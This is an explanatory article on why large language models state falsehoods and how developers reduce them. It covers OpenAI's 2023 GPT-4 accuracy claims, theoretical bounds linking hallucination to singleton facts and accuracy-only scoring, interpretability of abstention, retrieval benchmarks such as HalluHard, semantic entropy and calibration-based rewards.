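# Improving factual accuracy and reducing hallucinations in large language models

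## What OpenAI claimed in April 2023 and how user feedback was used

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on such models. They answer questions on almost any subject, but some of what they write is untrue. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Examples in OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* include wrong dates, fabricated quotations and references to nonexistent sources. Developers try to reduce such errors mainly by training models on human judgments of their answers and by letting them look things up.

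OpenAI described its efforts to improve accuracy in a blog post of April 5, 2023, *Our approach to AI safety*. SiliconANGLE's *Amid 'hallucinations,' OpenAI details how it's striving to improve the accuracy* (2023) noted that the post appeared just hours after President Biden had called on AI developers to take responsibility for the safety of their products. In a short passage headed "Improving factual accuracy", OpenAI explained that language models predict the next words from patterns they have seen before, and that the most likely words are sometimes false. It called accuracy a significant focus. It said it had made GPT-4, its newest model, more accurate by using ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as incorrect as "a main source of data", and that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. It also acknowledged that much work remained, both in reducing hallucinations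 and in teaching the public about the tools' limits.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows GPT-4 giving a likely but false answer to a question from TruthfulQA, a public test that pairs each question with tempting wrong answers. The question asks for the surname of an American guitarist and rock singer, the son of an actor, whose first name is Elvis. GPT-4 chose "Presley", but Elvis Presley's father was not an actor, and the right answer is "Perkins". In ordinary text, "Presley" follows "Elvis" far more often than "Perkins" does.

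That tendency towards the familiar word comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus. Given "The capital of France is", it learns to put a high probability on "Paris". Post-training covers the later stages, which use human feedback and other rewards to shape how the model answers. A model that has only been pretrained may follow a question with more questions, and post-training teaches it to reply. Much of this work relies on a reward model, a separate model that learns from human comparisons of answers and then scores new ones. If people keep preferring answers with the right date, the reward model should come to score correct dates higher.

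A model can also abstain, or decline to answer, for example by replying "I don't know" when asked for an obscure person's birthday. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, stated or implied, matches the share of its answers that are right. If a model gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence and about eighty are right, it is well calibrated, even though about twenty are wrong.

### What the 40% measured

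The 40% figure describes GPT-4's performance on tests that OpenAI built and ran itself. OpenAI's product page for GPT-4 qualifies the same number with the words "on our internal evaluations". The April post includes a link with the figure but omits those words, so a reader could easily take it for a statement about everyday use.

OpenAI's launch post of March 14, 2023, *GPT-4*, is more specific, reporting that the model scored 40% higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on "internal adversarial factuality evaluations". The technical report has almost the same sentence but gives the difference as 19 percentage points. An adversarial test uses questions chosen because models tend to get them wrong. This one covered nine categories (learning, technology, writing, history, mathematics, science, recommendations, code and business), and an answer counted as accurate when it agreed with a human's ideal response.

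A percentage point is a step on the scale of the score itself, while "40% higher" compares one score with another. If both numbers describe the same result, as the matching sentences suggest, they reveal the scores that OpenAI did not print. Let *p* be the accuracy of GPT-3.5, in per cent:

*p* + 19 = 1.4*p*, so 0.4*p* = 19 and *p* = 47.5.

GPT-4 then comes out at 66.5% correct, compared with 47.5% for the older model. The share of wrong answers fell from 52.5% to 33.5%, a drop of roughly 36%.

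These scores are inferred, and they depend on how OpenAI rounded. If "40%" stands for anything between 35% and 45%, GPT-4's accuracy could be anywhere from about 61% to 73%. The chart in the technical report is consistent with the estimate but doesn't confirm it, because it shows bars for each category without printed values, on an axis whose highest label is 80%.

Percentage points are easy to confuse with percentages. MoFo's *GPT-4 Release*, a briefing from a law firm that had OpenAI as a client, reported the 19-point increase as "19% higher". A 19% increase from 47.5% would give a score of only about 56.5%.

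The *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks that OpenAI published with the release, briefly describes how the company measured hallucinations. To test for open-domain hallucinations, which are false claims about the world that don't refer to any supplied text, OpenAI collected real-world material that had been flagged as untrue, reviewed it, and made a corrected "factual" set where it could. It then compared the models' output with that set and also had people evaluate the output. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when a model instructed to use only a given text adds something that isn't there, such as a detail in a summary that the article never contained. GPT-4 scored 19 points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones.

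Because the test was built from known failures, its questions are harder than average, so a third of answers wrong on this test does not mean a third wrong in ordinary conversation. The comparison may also overstate the newer model's improvement. If the flagged material came from ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, the test consisted of questions the older model was already known to get wrong. A model that made just as many errors overall, but on different questions, would have scored better on this test without being more accurate in general. OpenAI's published description is not detailed enough to show how large this effect was. For later accuracy claims, such as those in *Introducing GPT-5*, OpenAI also used prompts representative of real ChatGPT traffic.

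OpenAI did not report how often either model abstained on the 2023 test. Accuracy scores usually give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, which rewards guessing, as OpenAI later argued in *Why language models hallucinate*.

An early outside test seemed to contradict OpenAI. NewsGuard, a service that rates news sites, prompted the models to produce 100 false narratives from its catalogue. Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster (2023), in *Misinformation Monitor*, reported that GPT-3.5 produced 80 of them and GPT-4 produced all 100. Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* (2023) reported this result alongside the 40% claim. According to SME Futures' *OpenAI ChatGPT, Google Bard spreading news-related misinformation*, NewsGuard later got nearly the same result with a different 100 narratives and concluded that user feedback had not yet led to better safeguards.

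Both findings can be true. NewsGuard tested whether a model would write falsehoods on request, and OpenAI tested whether it answered factual questions correctly. A model could improve at answering factual questions and still be more willing and able to write persuasive falsehoods. NewsGuard's result is a good reason to doubt that GPT-4 was safer against misuse, but it has little bearing on hallucination.

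### How a flag became training data

The system card explains, at least in outline, how a user's complaint about one model could make another model more accurate, which the April post does not explain.

After pretraining, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to imitate examples of good responses written by human trainers. Trainers also ranked several answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model to predict which answer the average trainer would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning. GPT-4 produced answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-4 to make high-scoring answers more likely.

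OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual, gathered additional labelled comparisons, and trained its reward models on the resulting data. For example, if a user flags an answer that gives the wrong year for a treaty, a labeller compares it with an answer that gives the right year and marks the second as better. The reward model is trained on many such comparisons, and during reinforcement learning GPT-4 receives a lower reward for the kind of answer that the labeller rejected.

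A flag shows where the older model failed, so labellers don't have to search for errors among millions of unremarkable answers. The correction has to come from the comparison, which is only as good as the labeller's knowledge or willingness to look things up. OpenAI did not say how many flags or comparisons it used. The card also doesn't mention any step to keep the flagged material used for training separate from the flagged material used for testing. If the two overlapped, some of the 19 points would reflect training on similar or even identical questions.

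For closed-domain hallucinations OpenAI used a separate method, in which GPT-4 produced the comparisons itself:

1. GPT-4 receives a prompt and writes a response.
2. GPT-4 receives the prompt and the response together, with an instruction to list every hallucination. If it finds none, the process moves on.
3. GPT-4 receives the prompt, the response and the list, and rewrites the response without the hallucinations.
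4. GPT-4 checks the new version in the same way. If it finds nothing, OpenAI keeps the original and the rewrite as a training pair. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

OpenAI mixed these pairs into the reward model's training data. The method suits closed-domain errors because the evidence is already in the prompt. A model can find an invented detail in a summary by comparing the summary with the article. But if it gives a false birth date from memory, it has no source text to check the date against and may well approve the error when it reviews its answer.

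Even in the closed-domain case, the rewrite is free of hallucinations only "according to GPT-4", as the card puts it. OpenAI also measured closed-domain hallucinations using both human evaluations and GPT-4 as an automatic grader. An error that GPT-4 reliably overlooks could therefore get through the training and part of the test. The card does not report the human and GPT-4 results separately for the 29-point gain, so that figure deserves some caution.

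### Whether feedback caused the improvement

OpenAI's April 2023 post said that user feedback had improved GPT-4's accuracy and, in the next sentence, that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to be factual. The feedback doesn't necessarily explain that increase, because the two models differed in much more than their feedback data, as OpenAI's own staff had said three weeks earlier.

The day after GPT-4's release, Fortune published interviews with several of its researchers in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says...* (Kahn, 2023). When Kahn asked how the company had reduced hallucinations, the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, replied, "We just teach it not to hallucinate." His colleague Jakub Pachocki thought part of the gain came from the model's greater size and the larger amount of pretraining data. Ryan Lowe, who co-led the alignment team, pointed to about six months of post-training,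 which used human feedback, some of it from ChatGPT users, along with extra examples of accurate question-answering and simulated conversations that GPT-4 had generated. In a later safety update, OpenAI again gave part of the credit to "smarter models which typically make fewer factual errors".

To separate these causes, someone would have to train GPT-4 twice, with and without the flagged answers, and give both versions the same test. OpenAI published no such comparison. Outsiders could not make even a rough estimate, because the company withheld the model's size, its training method and how it built the dataset. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), a transparency report on GPT-4, scored the company zero on disclosing the amount of data.

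There is some evidence that post-training as a whole greatly improved accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the test with the Elvis question, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before post-training and far better after it. In the system card, OpenAI credits its work on hallucinations with raising accuracy on tests such as TruthfulQA from 30% for "an earlier version" to around 60%. But user flags were just one part of post-training, and these results don't isolate their effect. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not checked whether TruthfulQA questions had slipped into the post-training data.

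The same stage of training also made GPT-4's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, OpenAI found that the average gap between the two was 0.7 percentage points before post-training, which is close to perfect calibration, and 7.4 points afterwards.

User feedback probably helped, but nobody outside OpenAI can estimate by how much. People can flag only the errors they notice, and they are less likely to notice a wrong answer about an unfamiliar subject. An invented reference looks just like a real one until somebody searches for it. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that the model's mistakes were often more convincing than those of earlier models, because of an authoritative tone or because they sat among accurate details. Users who have found a model reliable on subjects they know may also stop checking its answers on unfamiliar ones.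 As accuracy improves, the remaining errors are therefore likely to be the ones that users report least.

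## Why models state falsehoods, and why training does not remove them

The most developed explanation of why models state falsehoods comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), whose Nature paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* revises OpenAI's 2025 preprint *Why language models hallucinate*. They argue that pretraining produces false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that the tests developers use to compare finished models then reward guessing.

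### Errors that begin in pretraining

Large models rarely misspell words, but they readily invent dates. They can learn spelling because it follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays don't follow a pattern, so a model can't work one out if it wasn't in that text. OpenAI compares this to sorting photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled pictures, but it can't learn to work out a pet's birthday from its face, however many pictures it has.

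To make the idea precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid, and prove that writing is at least as hard. They divide all the plausible texts a model might produce into a set *V* of valid texts and a set *E* of errors. The judging task is a test in which half the items are valid texts from the same source as the training data and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The misclassification rate is the share of items that the model sorts wrongly, and the theorem is:

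error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The error rate here is the probability that a text the model generates is false. The factor of 2 arises because each false text makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test items, but a model that wrongly accepts it must generate it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice that share. A model that rejects a valid text gives it too little probability, and if the model is calibrated, most of the missing probability goes to errors.

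The first correction term, |*V*|/|*E*|, is the number of valid texts divided by the number of false ones. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with dates. The second, δ (delta), measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model produces the texts above the threshold and how often they occur in the source of the training data. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model that produced these texts too often or too rarely could improve its predictions just by rescaling their probabilities. GPT-4's almost perfect calibration before post-training is consistent with this.

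Suppose a model has to give a birthday it has never seen and cannot abstain. It spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, so each gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The model therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. Its error rate must then be at least twice one half minus 1/364, or about 99.7%. This is consistent with a random guess, which fails 364 times out of 365.

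### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use the training data to estimate how often a model will err on arbitrary facts such as birthdays. They use the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the data divided by *N*, the number of training examples.

A model may well get a singleton right. The singleton rate matters because it indicates how many facts are missing from the data altogether, an idea that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. If a fifth of the observations in a large sample are of things that appear only once, then about a fifth of any further observations will be of things the sample does not contain. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data are singletons, a pretrained model should state a false birthday about 20% of the time or more. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

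err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here min|*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions allows. The 2 above it reflects the two valid replies to each question, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with *N* allows for chance in the sample, and δ is again miscalibration. For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong dates and 100 million training examples:

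- 2/364 ≈ 0.005
- (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000 ≈ 0.015
- err ≥ 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

A model with δ close to zero would therefore give a false birthday at least 18% of the time. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about 20.1% in this case, so the bound could not be much higher. The bound is much weaker with less data, because the chance term is 0.12 at a million examples and 0.90 at 10,000, where the bound rules out almost nothing.

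The names of capital cities appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Most references to books and articles should also appear several times, because authors publicise their work, yet models are notorious for inventing them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only sets a minimum, but it means singletons don't explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

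Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models small enough to control closely. They first used bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence only from the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film facts that listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 statements. A hallucination might pair a real film with the wrong director. Miao and Kearns raised the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often facts repeated in the training data. The hallucination rate (here, the share of generated statements that were false) rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate stayed below the singleton rate because calibration also worsened, and the bound subtracts miscalibration.

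They then trained two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, older language models from Google and OpenAI, on 10,000 invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, the models hallucinated less when the data had fewer singletons. The theory also implies that a deliberately miscalibrated model could hallucinate less. To test this, the researchers repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last part of training. In the smaller T5 model, hallucination fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, but repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8–10%.

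These results support the general relationship but don't test the exact inequality, which Miao and Kearns treated only as a guide. The models were small and the facts highly structured. The journal, PNAS, lists "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology" as reviewers. Their initials and employers match Kalai and Vempala, who first proposed the theory. A replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

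### Other sources of error

Some errors come from the way a model represents text. According to OpenAI's preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The word contains one D, but the model receives it in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

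Training data also contain falsehoods, which models repeat. The theorems assume error-free data, so real error rates may well be higher than the bounds. Post-training has somewhat reduced this repetition, particularly of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

Unfamiliar questions cause errors too, especially when they resemble familiar ones. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites a well-known riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy, saying "he is my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. If the mother dies instead, the surgeon is obviously the father, but models have given answers such as "the boy's other mother". The article argues that OpenAI pays too little attention to this problem, because a model can't admit ignorance it can't detect. The objection is fair,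 since better incentives would help most where a model has some internal sign that it is unsure, and the riddle may produce no such sign.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues think that accuracy scoring discourages this, because a right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. The best guess has some chance of being right, so its expected score is higher than that of abstaining, however unsure the model is. On 365 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that guesses will on average get one right and 364 wrong, which would rank it above a model that admits ignorance every time.

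The same thing happens with real models. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on it without web search:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |

The older o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the researchers told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. This suggests that o4-mini's earlier lead came from guessing more often rather than from greater knowledge.

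Kalai and colleagues checked how common this kind of scoring is by reviewing ten evaluations featured on four influential leaderboards in mid-2025, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (a broad academic test). Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know", and the exception, WildBench, gave only a little. WildBench uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a hallucination could score higher than an honest refusal.

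Ten evaluations are a small sample, but developers report results on many of them when they release models. It is less certain how much the scoring contributes to hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose training data and methods partly by their effect on benchmark scores. A change that replaces wrong answers with abstentions would then leave scores unchanged, or lower them if it also lost a few lucky guesses. This is plausible, but their experiments only tested finished models and did not compare models trained under different scoring rules.

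### What happens inside a model

Researchers at Anthropic have looked for the mechanism that determines whether a model answers or abstains. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They built an approximate copy of its network out of "features", units that tend to become active for a recognisable concept, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others, and checked the results by turning features up or down in the original model.

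One test question concerned an unknown person, Michael Batkin. When asked to continue the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as ordinary text, the model wrote "Pickleball", which is the kind of guess that pretraining encourages. When asked in the chat format which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and declined to name one.

In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. The model answers only if something switches this group off. For Michael Jordan, features representing known people and known answers switched it off, and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers activated those same features for Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model named sports more or less at random, including chess.

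The model's default of declining to answer can also switch off by mistake. When the researchers asked it for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the study.

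The model seems to have treated a familiar name as a sign that it knew the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls this a "misfire" of the circuit. Such misfires may help explain why invented references are so common, since a well-known author's name can appear thousands of times in the training data without the model reliably learning what that person wrote.

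Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal signals for whether a model recognises a person or thing. Changing these signals could make a chat model refuse questions about known subjects or invent details about unknown ones. The signals were first identified in a model that had only been pretrained, which suggests that models learn to recognise familiar names during pretraining and learn to use that recognition to decide when to refuse during post-training.

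The Anthropic account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be far stronger than the network's normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The circuit is good evidence of one way hallucinations arise, but nobody has shown what share of them it accounts for.

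### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to prove that no language model can be free of hallucination. They represent the truth as a function that a computer could in principle calculate and that gives exactly one correct output for every input. Under their definition, a model hallucinates if its output differs from that function's for at least one input, however much the model has been trained.

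The proof uses diagonalization. It starts with a table that has every model, at every stage of its training, down the side and every possible question along the top. The correct answer to the first question is defined to differ from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second from the second model's, and so on, so every model in the table is wrong about something. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

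The argument is valid, but it constructs the truth to contradict the models. It shows that no model can learn every conceivable function, but it doesn't establish how often a model must be wrong about medicine or history. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero. The model still fails on infinitely many questions, but users may almost never ask them, as with questions more than a million words long. The proof doesn't remove the problem of singletons, where the data are insufficient.

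*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) restates the pessimistic view and adds an argument from the halting problem, the task of telling whether a given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve it for all programs, so a model that has to answer yes or no will be wrong about infinitely many of them. The theorem does not apply to a model that can also answer "I don't know".

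OpenAI's reply to the inevitability claim relies on this option. The preprint describes a simple program that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can calculate or look up in a database of questions and answers, and otherwise replies "I don't know". In this account, hallucinations are inevitable only for models that closely match the distribution of their training text, as pretrained models do. A model that abstains when it should must depart from that distribution, which makes δ large, but its stated confidence can still be well calibrated.

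The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, because they define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues are right if any departure from a single correct output counts, including "I don't know", while Kalai and colleagues are right if only false statements count and a model may always abstain. Xu and colleagues accept that a model which never answers never hallucinates, and they limit their practical conclusion to "useful" models, which must eventually answer some question outside their training data. Their most general theorem also excludes models that receive knowledge from an outside source, such as a database. Researchers usually mean something closer to Kalai and colleagues' definition, under which hallucination is avoidable in principle.

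Avoiding errors by declining to answer reduces coverage, the share of questions that a model answers. OpenAI's imaginary program makes no errors, but it would be useless for most of what people ask. GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA are a more realistic example. When it behaved normally, its share of right answers was 5.8 percentage points lower than when it was told to guess, but its share of wrong answers was 55.9 points lower, so it avoided nearly ten errors for each right answer it lost. That is a good trade-off for most purposes, but the model left 63% of the questions unanswered and was still wrong on more than half of those it did answer.

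## How retrieval, calibration and changed scoring reduce errors

GPT-5-mini avoided many errors on SimpleQA by abstaining, but it could not look up the facts it lacked. Retrieval supplies those facts. A program searches the web or a database for relevant documents and gives them to the model to base its answer on.

### From a question to a cited answer

A typical retrieval system works in four steps:

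1. The model turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns a list of pages, and the system selects the passages that look most relevant.
3. The system adds those passages to the prompt, next to the question.
4. The model writes an answer from the passages and cites a source for each claim.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* explains that retrieval leaves the model unchanged, so a hospital, for example, can update the answers by updating its documents. Retrieval also makes an open-domain question more like a closed-domain one, because the evidence is in the prompt.

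Web search greatly improves accuracy on short questions. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 49% of SimpleQA questions correctly without search, while *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 95.1% for GPT-5's reasoning version with web search. That leaves little room for improvement, since about 3% of the test's questions or answers are probably faulty.

Longer answers on specialised subjects are harder to get right, and each step can go wrong. The search may find nothing useful, and the model may then answer from memory in the same confident tone when it should abstain. The search may also return a wrong source, such as an outdated page or one about a different person with the same name, and the model may repeat its contents faithfully. Even with a good source, the model can misread the passage, for instance by applying a result about children to adults.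 It can also cite a real, relevant document that doesn't contain the claim. Readers rarely catch this error because the link works and the page is on the right subject.

Fan and colleagues designed their HalluHard benchmark to catch unsupported citations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on programming. A second language model writes a follow-up question to each of the first two answers, so every conversation has three turns. The model under test must cite a source for each factual claim.

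An automatic judge then picks out individual claims, looks up the sources and reads their full text where it can, including PDFs. It checks whether each source exists as cited and supports the claim. In one case, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited a real paper, but that paper requires answers that do not change over time.

A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In programming, where citations are rare, the judge looks for invented packages, functions and arguments, and any one of these fails the whole answer. To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 opening questions from each of the other three subjects, but all 200 on programming. They report results with search for two models that were among the strongest available in early 2026. The table gives hallucination rates as percentages.

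| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Opus 4.5 on programming, though differences that small could be due to chance.

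Most of the remaining errors are in the content. On the research questions, search reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still did not support 51.6% of its claims, down from 73.8%. For Opus 4.5, unsupported content fell much further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons why these errors persist. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so they wrote about papers they had not read in full. GPT-5.2 also cited more research papers, while Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedic pages, whose text is easier to reach.

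These rates count a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, but not an accurate summary of a mistaken page, so they differ from the share of statements that are false. In a check of about 120 claims, the judge's verdict on content matched the human verdict 87.9% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

Errors can also carry over from one answer to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, probably because the model treats its own earlier text as evidence. In programming conversations, the rate fell over time because the follow-up questions tended to be narrower.

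In a separate test of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues compared invented artworks and papers with real but obscure ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items and guessed more often on the obscure ones. This fits Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can switch off a model's default of declining to answer. Such guessing is also a problem for retrieval, because a model that wrongly treats a fact as known may not search for it.

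### Measuring and training confidence

If a model's confidence were reliable, a system could use it to decide when to search or abstain. But post-training can make that confidence less reliable, as it did with GPT-4. Part of the reason may be that developers often train models on questions with checkable answers and score them only as right or wrong, as benchmarks do, which rewards guessing. This may not fully explain GPT-4's case, because its training relied on a reward model's scores.

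Asking a model the same question several times can reveal uncertainty without retraining. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug. When asked for the drug's target, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. Answers that change at random suggest that the model is uncertain.

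Simply comparing the words would exaggerate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. The researchers therefore drew ten answers and used another language model to group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. They then calculated the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how widely a set of outcomes is spread:

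semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each group, which in the simplest version is its share of the answers. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning. When the entropy is high, a system can abstain, warn the user or run a search.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions. If we pick at random one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the second has the higher semantic entropy 79% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and entropy calculated from the wording alone gave 69%. The method also worked on short biographies written by GPT-4, which the researchers first split into 150 separate claims. It sometimes raised false alarms, for example by treating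 "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers. The models are old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

The method can't detect an error that a model repeats consistently. A model that has learned a common misconception may state it ten times out of ten, which gives an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only "confabulations", their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

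Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to state its confidence accurately. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and receives:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer costs only 0.01.

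Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60%, its expected reward is 0.36, but if it claims certainty, this falls to 0.20. In general, if an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating *p*, which earns *p*² on average. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

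If the reward measured only calibration, a model could score perfectly by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Under the combined reward, this scores 0, which is less than *p*². But with a logarithmic penalty, another standard way of scoring forecasts, an answer with a 10% chance of being right would score about −0.23 on average even at the correct confidence, so an answer certain to be wrong would score higher.

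Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. An error of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points. The last two columns show averages over six other tests, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

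| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the calibration reward almost eliminated the gap between confidence and accuracy, with little loss of accuracy. On the other tests, the gap was still large at 21 points, but less than half what it was after ordinary training. Ordinary training had made calibration on those tests worse than in the untrained model. The model trained with the calibration reward also sometimes gave high confidence to two answers that could not both be right. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty, without any new training, reduced its error on HotpotQA only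 from 0.37 to 0.34.

Later researchers have built on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning to the figure it gives with its answer, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the approach to models that consider several possible answers instead of only the most likely one.

Good calibration doesn't by itself reduce the number of false statements. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error. Either the user still has to act on the stated confidence, or a system has to withhold answers when it falls below some level.

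### Telling the model what an error costs

How sure a model should be before it answers depends on the stakes. A wrong guess about an acronym usually does little harm, while a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", test questions that state how errors and abstentions will be scored. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in exams, but benchmarks have usually applied them only after the model has answered, so it can't take them into account.

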